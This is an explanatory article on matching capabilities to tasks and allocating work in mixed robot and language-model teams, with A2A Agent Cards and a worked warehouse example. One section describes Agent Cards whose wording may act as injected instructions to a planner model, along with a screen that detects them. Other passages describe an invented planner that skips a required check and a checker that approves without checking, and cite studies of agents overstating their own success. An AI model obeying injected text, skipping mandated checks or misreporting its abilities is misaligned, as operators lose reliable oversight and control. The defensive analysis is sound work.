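# Coordinating AI agents with different capabilities: matching agents to tasks, allocating the work and tracing failures

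## The problem and a worked case

A heterogeneous team is a group of agents that share a job but differ in what they can do. An agent here is a robot, program or language model that chooses actions towards a task and carries them out. Team members may differ in their sensors, skills, tools, speed, cost and reliability. Running such a team involves, roughly in this order, describing what each agent can do, checking that against what each task needs, assigning the tasks, passing results from one agent to the next and, if the job fails, working out who or what caused the failure.

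Vazquez (2026), in *Robots con inteligencia artificial trabajando en equipo sin ayuda humana*, describes a field test of such a team. A NASA project called ASTRA sent three robots over test grounds in Blacksburg, Virginia, on missions comparable to exploring Mars. A drone went first, because it could cover a lot of ground, and picked a site that fitted the scientific goals human experts had set. Scheduling software then weighed the risks against the likely scientific return and chose the best robot for the investigation. If the drone spotted something else worth investigating, it paused its task, reworked the plan and called in the robots needed for the new task.

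### From "who is free?" to "who can do it?"

If every robot in a depot is identical, a dispatcher only needs to know which ones are idle. In *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems*, Karam, Lin and colleagues (2026) study teams that lend robots to one another, and they express mathematically how this changes when the robots differ. The value of a team's work is a function F(n) of the number n of robots in it if the robots are identical, but a function F(S) of the set S of members if they differ. Swapping one robot for another can then change the result even though the number of robots stays the same.

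That makes planning much harder. For identical robots, if each extra one adds something but no more than the one before, a simple rule for trading between teams reaches the best overall allocation. This guarantee does not directly apply to mixed teams, and Karam and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They trained a neural network to approximate the answer and tested it on 15 physical robots fighting a modelled fire. The robots reached the threshold for stopping the fire in all five trials when the network moved them between teams, and in two of five when the teams were fixed. The gap is large, though there were only five pairs of trials.

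A *capability* is something an agent can do or supply, and a *requirement* is a capability, or an amount of one, that a task needs. *LLM-HBT* (2025), which describes a planning system for mixed robot teams, uses the strictest test of whether a robot can do a task. Each robot i has a set Aᵢ of actions it can perform, such as taking off or grabbing, and each task τ has a set A_τ of actions it needs. The robot can take the task alone only if A_τ ⊆ Aᵢ, meaning that its set includes every needed action. A robot that lacks one of them can't take the task alone, even if it is idle. This yes-or-no condition is called *feasibility*. In practice it must also cover quantities, since a robot that can lift may not be able to lift enough.

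### Robots, language models and mixtures

The differences within a robot team are mostly physical, and an engineer can measure many of them. *Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) lists mobility, sensing, manipulation, payload, reach, endurance, communication and tolerance of the environment. Some of these are categories (has a gas sensor) and some are amounts (lifts 8 kg). Circumstances also matter, since a robot with all the right hardware is a poor candidate if it is at the far end of the site with a low battery. NASA JPL describes the NeBula system, which coordinates walking, flying, wheeled and tracked robots and matches their capabilities to roles during the mission.

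Differences between language models are harder to see from outside, and researchers disagree on which ones count. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (2026) calls a team heterogeneous only if at least two of its agents run on different underlying models. A survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), also counts agents with different responsibilities or different access to information. The broader definition is more useful for assigning work, because two copies of the same model are not interchangeable if only one can open the customer database. Mixing models can also improve results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of formal logic, a team of eight agents on mixed models beat the best single-model team of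 the same size by up to 14.28 percentage points. Mixing can save money too. *Dr. MAS* (2026) used a larger model to verify answers and smaller ones to search and answer. Performance barely changed, while delay fell by 31.6% and cost by 41.8%.

In mixed teams of robots and language models, a model's judgement directs a machine's movements. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Kumar, 2025) presents a drone and a ground vehicle that carry out missions given in ordinary language. A language-model planner reasons over maps that the two robots build and share when they have a connection. In another pairing, Spot, a walking robot from Boston Dynamics, can photograph the gauges in a factory, and a Google DeepMind model can interpret the pictures. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the previous version of that model read instruments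 correctly 23% of the time, while the new one managed 86%, or 93% when it could zoom in and run code on the image. The remaining 7% of readings are a problem for any person or robot that acts on them, and a robot in perfect working order may turn a valve because the model misread a gauge.

### The flooded warehouse

In this invented example, a pipe has burst in a warehouse, water is covering the floor, and there may be a gas leak. Three robots are on site.

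| Robot | Camera | Gas sensor | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone D | yes | yes | none |
| Rover R | yes | yes | 60 N grip, 1.2 m reach, 8 kg payload |
| Rover S | no | yes | 45 N grip, 0.9 m reach, 6 kg payload |

Three tasks each need one robot. The table gives the minutes that each robot would take.

| Task | D | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the ceiling | 4 | 9 | cannot |
| Read the gas level | 6 | 5 | 8 |
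| Close the valve | cannot | 7 | 15 |

"Cannot" means that an assignment is infeasible. D has no arm, so it couldn't close the valve even with unlimited time, and S has no camera. The numbers are a simple measure of *suitability*, which is how well an agent fits a task. A planner uses them to rank the agents that can do the task, and here lower is better. Both rovers can close the valve, but R is about twice as fast.

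*Task allocation* is deciding which agent or group does which task, and when. Picking the best robot for each task separately does not always give the lowest total time. R reads the gas level fastest, but sending it there leaves the valve to S, which needs 15 minutes for that task. Sending D to the ceiling, S to the gas and R to the valve gives the lowest total time, 19 minutes.

The robots also have to carry a 12 kg pump, which none of them can lift alone. R and S have payloads of 8 and 6 kg, or 14 kg in total, so in principle they can carry it as a *coalition*, a group of agents assigned to one task together. The total slightly overstates their spare capacity, because if the weight splits evenly, S carries 6 kg and is exactly at its limit.

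*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026) separates tasks similarly. Some, like the gas reading, are open to any robot with one particular capability. Others suit only one type of robot. A third kind needs a group whose combined capabilities meet the requirement, and work can't start until the whole group has arrived. A coalition can make sense even when one robot could do the task alone. Automated Warehouse's *UMass Amherst designs a multi-robot team that shares situational awareness* gives the example of a 7 lb box, two robots that can lift 4 lb each and one that can lift 10 lb. It can be better for one small robot to wait for the other so they can lift the box together, leaving the larger robot free for a heavier load.

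Three models assist the robots. V is a vision model that reads labels in photographs. P is a planner that splits the job into subtasks and orders other agents to do them. An agent with this role is called an *orchestrator*. C is a checker that must approve P's orders before a robot acts on them.

### How a bad description becomes a worker's failure

Suppose that S's description lists a camera that a technician removed last month. D is busy, so P sends S to photograph the ceiling. S drives to the right spot but returns no picture, and the log records a failed task under S's name. A supervisor who reads the log might order repairs to S or stop trusting it with photographs, but neither response would correct the description. The error in the description led P to assign S a task it couldn't do, so S failed even though it did all it could.

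Overstating or understating an agent's capability can do the same damage. When Weiner and Korpan altered the capability profiles of simulated robots by up to 20%, the top-ranked robot changed for about 10% of tasks under the most stable of ten scoring methods and for 35% under the two most sensitive. The most stable method probably did well partly because it scored every robot zero on assembly tasks, leaving them tied with no order to change.

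A further problem is that language-model agents usually describe themselves. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard that lets agents find and call one another, each agent publishes a machine-readable description called an *Agent Card*. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that a card lists skills but has no field for how often the results are right, so a careful agent and an overconfident one can publish identical cards. Mittal imagines a planner that hands part of a contract review to an agent advertising exactly the right skill and gets back a fluent but wrong summary, with no error message. If three agents work in sequence, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³). *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) notes that an orchestrator can also misroute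 a task when descriptions overlap or leave out a relevant capability.

Mittal's argument is theoretical, but Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured something close to it. They ran 240 simulated contract reviews in which a router chose among reviewers that bid for the work and rated their own ability. One clause in the contract broke company policy, and only the legal reviewer had access to that policy. The router chose a different reviewer in 149 runs (62.1%). When the legal reviewer got the contract, it caught the clause 84.1% of the time. A generalist, which got more than half of the contracts, caught it 35.4% of the time. The router's choices were not random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who read only the finished reviews would conclude that the generalist was careless, because the reviews alone would not show that it had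 no access to the policy.

Even a good match between agent and task can fail if the task changes when it is delegated. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that orchestrators passing search questions to other agents added details that weren't in the user's question more often than agents that did their own searching. If an added detail is wrong, the worker may correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked.

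### The run that fails

The warehouse team goes wrong even though every description is accurate. Valve 3, which feeds the burst pipe, is on the same wall as valve 8, which feeds the sprinklers.

1. D photographs the label on valve 8. The picture is sharp.
2. V misreads the label and reports valve 3.
3. P must obtain a second reading before it orders anyone to close a valve. It skips this and writes a plan for R to close the valve in the photograph.
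4. C, which should compare the reading with the photograph, approves the plan.
5. R drives to that valve and closes it, exactly as ordered. The sprinklers lose their supply and the water keeps rising.

Either P's second reading or C's check would have caught the misreading. But R is the last name in the log and R's arm closed the wrong valve, which makes R look responsible. Records can also be plainly wrong. In one customer-service run that Ma and colleagues examined, an agent handed a case to the billing agent and then closed the ticket itself, and the system recorded both the missed target and the manager's warning against the wrong role.

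Diagnosing a run like this starts with a *trace*, the ordered record of which agent acted, on what input, and with what output and tool results. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress the importance of recording inputs, which many logs omit. In the warehouse, a log of outputs alone would show that V reported "valve 3" but not the photograph V received, so nobody could tell whether V misread the photograph or the photograph itself was bad.

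*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, base it on the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. To test a step, one keeps everything before it, replaces the mistaken action with a correct one and lets the later steps adjust. If V reads the label properly, R closes the right valve. If P asks for the second reading, or if C does its check, the misreading is found. So the run contains three decisive errors, at steps 2, 3 and 4. R made no mistake, so it has no decisive error. Published rules disagree about which of the three errors to blame.

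Researchers score an attribution method against labels from human experts. *Agent-level accuracy* is how often the method names the labelled agent, and *step-level accuracy* is how often it names the exact labelled step. In this run each agent acts once, so identifying the agent also identifies the step. In a long log the same agent may act dozens of times, which makes the step much harder to find.

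Engineers can form a hypothesis about the cause by reading the trace. They can then test it with *counterfactual replay*, which restores the run to an earlier state, changes one thing and continues the run to see whether the outcome changes. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes two systems that take a similar approach. AgenTracer uses replay to generate training examples, and REFLECT patches a suspected cause and replays the run. In the warehouse case, engineers would restore a simulation to step 3, make P request the second reading and watch which valve R closes.

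*Causal responsibility* is how much an agent's action affected the outcome. V, P and C all have some of it, in shares that depend on the method of calculation. Those shares don't settle who has to pay for the water damage, which is a question of *accountability*, the duty of a person or organisation to explain, repair or pay. V cannot be accountable, but the warehouse operator or the company that supplied V might be.

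## Describe what each agent can do and what each task needs

In the warehouse, a single outdated entry sent rover S, which had no camera, to photograph a ceiling. How easily someone can catch such an error depends partly on the form of the description. Engineers use tables of numbers, formal vocabularies, ordinary sentences and, for agents that find each other over a network, Agent Cards.

### Numbers, symbols and sentences

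The simplest description is a matrix with a row for each robot and a column for each capability, or *trait*. If the columns are camera, gas sensor, grip (N), reach (m) and payload (kg), the warehouse robots have these rows:

- D = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- R = (1, 1, 60, 1.2, 8)
- S = (0, 1, 45, 0.9, 6)

In the first two columns, 1 means that the robot has the trait and 0 that it doesn't. The other columns hold amounts. Each task gets the same kind of row, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the ceiling photograph, so a program can compare it with a robot's row entry by entry. STRATA, a planning framework by Ravichandar, Shaw and Chernova (2020), uses one row for each type of robot, so a large fleet needs only a few rows. It also allows for differences in performance between robots of the same type, and distinguishes traits that add up across a group, such as payload, from those that don't.

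A matrix can't easily record the conditions under which a value holds. R's payload is a single number, but most arms can hold less at full reach, so R may not be able to hold 8 kg at 1.2 m. An engineer could add a column for payload at full reach, but someone would then have to measure it for every robot. A zero is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the robot lacks the trait or that nobody has checked.

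Symbolic descriptions handle conditions better. Sycara and colleagues (2002) designed LARKS, a language that software agents use to advertise and request services. A LARKS description has separate slots for the context, the inputs, the outputs and the constraints on each. OWL-S, a vocabulary for web services that its designers submitted to the web standards body W3C in 2004, also covers preconditions and effects. If R's valve-closing were an OWL-S service, the input would be the valve's number, the precondition would be that the valve is within reach, the output would be a message reporting the job done, and the effect would be a closed valve. Separating the output from the effect is useful because, in the failed run, R could have sent the right message even though it closed the wrong valve.

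An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that also records how its terms relate. If it lists a thermal camera as a kind of camera, a program can work out that a robot with a thermal camera has a camera. Factories use ontologies to describe machines. *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (Köcher et al., 2023) separates capabilities from skills. A capability describes a function without specifying how a machine performs it, and a skill is the program that performs it. Both rovers have the capability "close a valve", but their arms differ, so each may need its own program. A planner that works with capabilities doesn't have to change its plan when someone replaces the rover or rewrites the program.

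The difficulty is that everyone has to use the same vocabulary and somebody has to maintain it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, argue that fixed ontologies and handmade templates can't keep up with agents that gain new abilities as they run. They instead use a language model to turn each agent's profile into a list of numbers, so that "path planning" and "route optimization" get similar numbers even though they share no words. This handles synonyms well, but probably handles amounts less well. Profiles with 6 kg and 8 kg payloads may get nearly the same numbers, although only the second agent can carry a 7 kg box.

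Free text is the easiest form to write, and any language model can read it. The sentence "R can close most hand valves, but slowly if they are rusty" includes a condition that the matrix has no column for. But it doesn't specify which valves "most" covers, so two planners may read it differently, and an ordinary program can't check it.

### An Agent Card for rover R

An Agent Card puts free text inside a fixed structure. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines it as a document in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, are now wrong. According to PyTorchKR's *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), the latest release as of September, 1.0.1, corrects errors in the specification's text.

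A short card for R could look like this, with R's real network address in place of the words in brackets:

```json
{
  "name": "Rover R",
  "description": "Ground robot with a camera, a gas sensor and an arm.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(R's HTTPS address)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
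  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "close-valve",
      "name": "Close a valve",
      "description": "Turns a hand valve shut. Grip 60 N, reach 1.2 m.",
      "tags": ["arm", "valve"]
    },
    {
      "id": "read-gas",
      "name": "Read the gas level",
      "description": "Drives to a given point and measures gas there.",
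      "tags": ["gas", "sensor"]
    },
    {
      "id": "take-photo",
      "name": "Take a photograph",
      "description": "Photographs a given object or area.",
      "tags": ["camera"],
      "outputModes": ["image/jpeg"]
    }
  ]
}
```

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the current version, eight of them required. R's card has only those eight.

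| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Text about what R is, for people and models |
| `version` | The version of R, as opposed to the version of the protocol |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Where and how to reach R, in order of preference |
| `capabilities` | Optional protocol features, such as live progress updates |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The data formats R accepts and returns |
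| `skills` | What R can do |

The names are confusing because arms and cameras belong under `skills`, not in the `capabilities` field. An A2A skill is a description, so it is closer to what Köcher and colleagues call a capability. Each skill must have an `id`, a `name`, a `description` and `tags`. It may also have example requests, its own security requirements and its own data formats. The photograph skill sets its own format so that it can return an image instead of JSON. The card's optional fields cover the provider, documentation, an icon, login methods, security requirements and signatures.

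R's grip and reach appear only in a sentence, because a skill has no field for amounts. A model can probably read "60 N" correctly, but a program can't rely on finding it there. The specification lets a publisher declare an *extension*, with its own identifier and parameters, to hold the numbers. Only clients that support the extension can interpret them, so a warehouse could do this for its own robots but couldn't expect an outside planner to read them.

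### From publication to call

Suppose that P, the planner in the warehouse, has never worked with R. Getting from R's card to a working robot takes five steps.

1. **Publication.** R's operator puts the card on R's server at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
2. **Finding the address.** P needs to know which server to ask. Someone may have given it the address in advance, or it may look R up in a registry, which is a catalogue of agents.
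3. **Retrieval.** P downloads the card. It can keep a copy for as long as the server allows and then ask whether the card has changed.
4. **Selection.** P reads the descriptions and decides whether R suits the task. If P is a language model, the card's text goes into the model's input along with the task.
5. **Call.** P takes the first entry in `supportedInterfaces` that it can use and sends R a request at that address.

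The third step can leave an outdated description in use. Even if the operator removes the camera from S's card on the day the technician removes it from S, P may keep using its old copy of the card until that copy expires. A short expiry time reduces this risk but requires more downloads.

The second step is the least settled. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guide notes that the protocol has no standard interface for registries, so a client written for one may not work with another. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* listed consolidating the registry efforts as a roadmap item.

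Trying addresses at random isn't a realistic way to find agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory that checks the providers it already lists, found 421 with a card. Neither count covers cards on companies' internal networks, so the number of agents in use could be much higher. Only 258 of the 421 providers had a card that conformed to version 1.0.0 of the specification, so a client has to be ready for cards that don't fully follow it.

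### Searching by capability

P usually needs to find an agent that can close a valve, but it can read a card at a fixed address only if it already has the address. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by engineers at Ericsson, divides discovery into five parts: looking up candidates, naming them, describing them, establishing trust and interacting with them. A2A's fixed address covers lookup and description, while the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a separate open standard, covers all five.

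ANP agents also publish descriptions at a fixed path, but in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that ties fields to shared vocabularies. Each agent has a decentralised identifier with a cryptographic key that others can use to check its identity. ANP also specifies an index of these descriptions. An indexing service can collect them from known domains, or agents can submit their own. P could then search for valve-closing robots and find R without knowing its address, provided the index already listed R.

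Jimenez and colleagues consider AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service the most complete directory. Publishers label each agent with skills from a shared list of 15 broad categories and more than 100 specific skills. A client searches for a skill, learns which servers hold matching records and downloads the records from those servers. The shared list makes searching more predictable than free text does, but only for the skills it includes. The categories their survey mentions are software skills such as language processing and security, so a rover that closes valves may not have an obvious place among them. The service also doesn't natively index A2A cards.

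| Mechanism | How a client finds an agent | Search by capability |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Cards | Known host, registry or configuration | Not in the protocol |
| ANP | Known host or an index of descriptions | Partial |
| AGNTCY directory | Query to a network of directory servers | Yes, from a shared list of skills |
| Agent Directory | Query to a directory | Filters on name, type and tags |

The Agent Directory in the last row was proposed by Jimenez, the survey's first author. Its main advantage is that every registration expires unless renewed, so if R breaks down and stops renewing its entry, the entry disappears. The survey found no equivalent for descriptions at a fixed address, where a client that has already read a card isn't notified when the card changes.

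Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a larger system modelled on the one that translates internet domain names into addresses. A central root keeps a list of trusted registries, the registries check and record agents, and *resolvers* copy those records into an index that clients can search by capability. Resolvers leave out agents whose registration has expired or whose registry is no longer trusted. The prototype answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for almost any robot team, but a search can still return a robot that can't do the task.

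### What a signature proves

Since a language model may read the card, a dishonest publisher can write text to influence the model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe cards that exaggerate an agent's accuracy, list skills it doesn't have or include wording that the model may treat as an instruction. The planner reads this text before it contacts the agent, and often no person reads the card first.

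A publisher can sign a card with a secret key, and the client can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the key's holder signed it. If a trusted source has confirmed whose key it is, the client can also identify the publisher. But a signature does not show that the card's contents are true. If the operator of S signed a card that lists a camera and a technician later removed the camera, the signature would still be valid.

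A client can screen cards for misleading text. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screen that combines fixed rules with a language model and tested it on real cards into which they had inserted manipulations. With the best model, it caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Detection depended heavily on the model, and on a separate set of artificial cards it ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. When manipulation is rare, most flagged cards can be harmless even if the false alarm rate is low. If one card in 100 were manipulated, a screen with the best model's rates would flag about 97 manipulated cards and 168 harmless ones in every 10,000. It would therefore be reasonable to have a person review flagged cards instead of rejecting them automatically.

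### Declared and measured capability

Even an honest publisher can be wrong, so a planner should know whether an entry is a declaration or a measurement. The A2A specification describes skills as things an agent "is likely to succeed at", but, as Mittal pointed out, the card has no field for the likelihood of success. Guo and colleagues suggest three ways to check a declared capability: standard benchmarks, trials in a controlled environment and endorsements from other agents. Benchmarks and trials produce measurements, whereas an endorsement is another declaration, which may still be useful if the endorser has worked with the agent and has nothing to gain.

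A trial task for R could be to close a practice valve on a dry floor. The result only carries over if the real job is similar, and a rusty valve under 20 cm of water may not be. Even a perfect result in a small trial doesn't rule out a serious weakness. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still close the practice valve ten times out of ten in about 6% of trials (0.75¹⁰).

Track records come from real work, which makes them more relevant but harder to compare. If a planner sends all the rusty valves to R because R is stronger, R may get a worse record than S. A record can also go out of date when somebody changes the agent. An operator might replace the language model behind a card without changing anything a client can see. The card's `version` field helps only if the operator updates it and the planner stores each result with the version that produced it.

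A team can also learn its robots' abilities as they work. *Adaptive Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams with Evolving and Unknown Robot Capabilities* (Emam et al., 2020) describes a system that gives each robot a number for its effectiveness at each task. The system compares the robot's actual progress with its expected progress, adjusts the number and can then reassign the task. It doesn't need a model of what went wrong. If S kept slipping on the wet floor, its number for the valve task would fall even if the planner had no data on the water. The weakness is that slow progress isn't always the robot's fault. A jammed valve would lower R's number too, even though every other robot would have struggled with it.

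The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it will succeed, but language models are usually too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they went along. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

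The harm from this depends on the kind of error. *Calibration* is how well an agent's stated probabilities match its success rate. *Discrimination* is how well those probabilities separate the tasks it will complete from the rest. A planner that has the agent's past results can correct bad calibration. If tasks that an agent rates at 77% succeed 22% of the time, the planner can read 77% as 22%. It can't correct bad discrimination this way, because an agent that answers 77% for every task doesn't help the planner choose between them. So it makes sense to use self-predictions alongside past results, and not to compare the raw predictions of two agents.

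### Capabilities that change or run out

Some capabilities remain after use. For example, R still has its camera after it takes a photograph. Its payload capacity is unavailable while it carries something and returns when it puts the load down. Other tasks use up battery charge, fire-extinguishing foam or sample bags, and once any of these runs out, the robot can't do more tasks that need it until someone replenishes the supply. Software agents have similar limits, such as a spending cap or a daily quota of requests.

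These exhaustible capabilities have to be checked against all of an agent's tasks together. Suppose R's battery had 15 minutes of work left. R could photograph the ceiling (9 minutes), or read the gas level and close the valve (5 + 7 = 12 minutes), but it couldn't do all three (21 minutes). If task i uses eᵢ and the robot has E in total, the sum of eᵢ over its assigned tasks must be at most E. In practice the sum also has to include travel and a reserve for getting back to the charger.

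This creates a problem if two planners use the same robot. Both may read that R has 15 minutes of battery left, and one may assign it the valve while the other assigns it the ceiling. Either task is possible on its own, but together they take 16 minutes. The planners need a shared record in which each assignment reserves part of the battery before the work starts.

An Agent Card is a poor place for any of this because clients keep copies of the card, and a battery level can be wrong within minutes. Guo and colleagues instead have agents send an update when something important changes, such as when they gain a function or their performance drops. The capability cards that Zhang and colleagues propose include online status and an expiry time for the registration, which would show that R is switched on but not that its battery is nearly empty. It seems better to keep stable facts on the card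 and ask the robot for its battery level just before assigning the task. Any stored reading should include the time it was taken, so that a planner can tell how old it is.

### Writing down what a task needs

A task description should use the same traits and units as the descriptions of the agents, or nobody can compare them. It also has to cover things that aren't traits. For two of the warehouse jobs, it could look like this:

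| | Close valve 3 | Carry the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | An arm that can turn the valve | Arms that can hold the pump |
| Preferred | A camera to check the label on arrival | Robots that are already nearby |
| Amount | The force and reach the valve takes | 12 kg |
| Duration | 7 minutes for R, 15 for S | From lifting to setting down |
| Place | The valve labelled 3, next to valve 8 | From the pump to the flooded area |
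| Done when | Water has stopped flowing through valve 3 | The pump is in place and upright |

A *mandatory* requirement rules out every agent that doesn't meet it, while a *preferred* one only affects the ranking. If the camera were wrongly listed as mandatory for the valve, S would be ruled out even though it can close the valve, and no agent could do the job while R was busy. If the arm were listed as only preferred, a planner might send the drone.

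The required amounts should come from the task, not from the robot the author has in mind. Copying R's 60 N into the valve's requirement because R is the obvious choice would exclude S, which can also close the valve. Someone has to measure what the valve takes, which must be within S's 45 N of grip and 0.9 m of reach.

Duration is how long the agent has to keep a capability available, which is different from a deadline. One gas reading takes R 5 minutes. Watching the gas level for an hour needs the same sensor but far more battery. For the pump, both rovers have to be free at the same time for the whole trip.

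The task has to describe the place specifically enough to prevent confusion. "The valve on the north wall" might describe two valves in this warehouse, so the task should include the valve's label and, ideally, its position on a map. A2A messages can contain structured data as well as text, so P can send the valve number and the coordinates as separate fields.

The test of completion should describe the effect, preferably one that somebody other than the worker can observe. In the failed run, "R reports that it has closed the valve" would have passed, but "Water has stopped flowing through valve 3" would have failed. A flow meter on the pipe could have shown the mistake within minutes of R closing valve 8.

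## Check whether an agent fits a task

When the descriptions of the agents and the task use the same traits and units, a program can compare them in three steps. It rejects every agent that fails a mandatory requirement, scores the rest, and then accounts for current conditions such as distance and battery charge.

### Reject before scoring

The order matters because a combined score can hide a missing capability. Suppose a planner rates each robot from 0 to 1 on its arm, its closeness to the valve and its battery, and averages the ratings. D, the drone, has no arm but is hovering next to the valve with a full battery, so it gets 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. R is further away with a half-empty battery and gets 1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The planner would send D to close the valve, even though only R has an arm. Rejecting every robot without an arm before scoring the rest prevents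 this.

Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, use a very simple version of this order. Each of their simulated robots has one of three capabilities, and each task needs one of them. The first rule is that a robot can't get a task that needs a different capability, however close it is. The value of any other assignment is 1/(d + ε), where d is the robot's distance to the task and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, so the nearest matching robot has the highest value.

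Separating lasting capabilities from present conditions also helps, as Weiner and Korpan recommend. A planner can then store the result of comparing R's grip with the valve and recheck only the conditions. Some conditions only affect a robot's ranking, while others rule it out. A long drive would make R slower, but with five minutes of battery left it couldn't finish the seven-minute valve job.

A robot may also have enough of something but supply it too slowly, like a tanker with plenty of water and a thin hose. *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation* (2026) presents TRAITS, a planner that checks both the amount and the rate. In simulations, an earlier planner called ITAGS fell short by an average of 11.5% in amount and 41.6% in rate. Another, CTAS, fell short by 0.2% in amount and 36.2% in rate. TRAITS had no shortfall in either.

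### Scoring formulas

In the formulas below, rₖ is the amount of capability k that the task needs, aₖ is the amount the agent has, and K is the number of requirements. An engineer divides both amounts by a fixed scale so that amounts in different units, such as newtons and metres, can be compared. For the Jaccard score, A is the set of capabilities the agent has and T is the set the task needs.

| Method | Usual formula | Best value |
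|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0 if a hard rule fails, otherwise Σ wₖsₖ | 1 |
| Coverage | (number of requirements with aₖ ≥ rₖ) / K | 1 |
| Shortfall | Σ max(0, rₖ − aₖ) | 0 |
| Fuzzy | average of μₖ, which rises from 0 at a lower limit lₖ to 1 at rₖ | 1 |
| Jaccard | (size of A ∩ T) / (size of A ∪ T) | 1 |
| Cosine | Σ aₖrₖ / (√Σaₖ² × √Σrₖ²) | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aₖ − rₖ)² | 0 |

In the rule-based formula, sₖ measures how well the agent meets soft rule k on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Weighted shortfall multiplies each deficit by its importance. In the fuzzy formula, μₖ = (aₖ − lₖ)/(rₖ − lₖ) when aₖ is between the limits lₖ and rₖ.

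Suppose someone has measured valve 3 and found that it takes 40 N of grip and 0.8 m of reach. Dividing by 100 N and 2 m turns this requirement into (0.40, 0.40). R, with 60 N and 1.2 m, becomes (0.60, 0.60), and S, with 45 N and 0.9 m, becomes (0.45, 0.45). The Euclidean distances are:

- R: √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28
- S: √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07

A smaller distance means a closer match, so this method ranks S above R, even though R is stronger, reaches further and closes the valve in less than half the time. The formula counts R's extra strength as a mismatch, just as it would a weakness. Shortfall excludes the surplus and is zero for both rovers.

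Suppose someone oils the valve and clears the floor in front of it, so the job takes only 20 N and 0.4 m. Both rovers should look at least as suitable as before. Shortfall stays at zero, but the Euclidean distance grows to 0.57 for R and 0.35 for S.

Cosine similarity has a different problem because it compares only the proportions of two lists of numbers, not how large the numbers are. Both rovers have grip and reach in the same proportion as the original valve task, so both get the maximum score of 1. A toy arm with 4 N of grip and 8 cm of reach would also score 1.

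Jaccard similarity gives an agent a lower score for each capability the task doesn't need. The gas reading needs only a gas sensor. D has a gas sensor and a camera, and S has a gas sensor and an arm, so each scores 1/2. R has all three and scores 1/3, although it reads the gas level fastest.

Coverage and fuzzy scoring differ when an agent falls slightly short. If the valve took 50 N to close, S would meet one of the two requirements and have a coverage of 0.5. Fuzzy scoring with a lower limit of 40 N would give S half credit for grip and full credit for reach, or 0.75 overall. Partial credit makes sense if 50 N is a rough estimate, but it is misleading if the valve doesn't move below 50 N, because S then can't close it.

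Penalising surplus can still make sense, because sending R to a valve that S could close may leave nobody for a job that only R can do. STRATA, the framework from Ravichandar and colleagues, therefore offers two goals. *Exact matching* minimises the squared difference between the required and the supplied traits, and *minimum matching* counts only the deficit. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) measures both kinds of mismatch but also reports separately how many robots each method uses. Keeping resource use separate from mismatch seems better, because how much tying up R affects the team depends on the other tasks and not on how closely its grip matches the valve. A planner that assigns all the tasks together can account for that effect directly.

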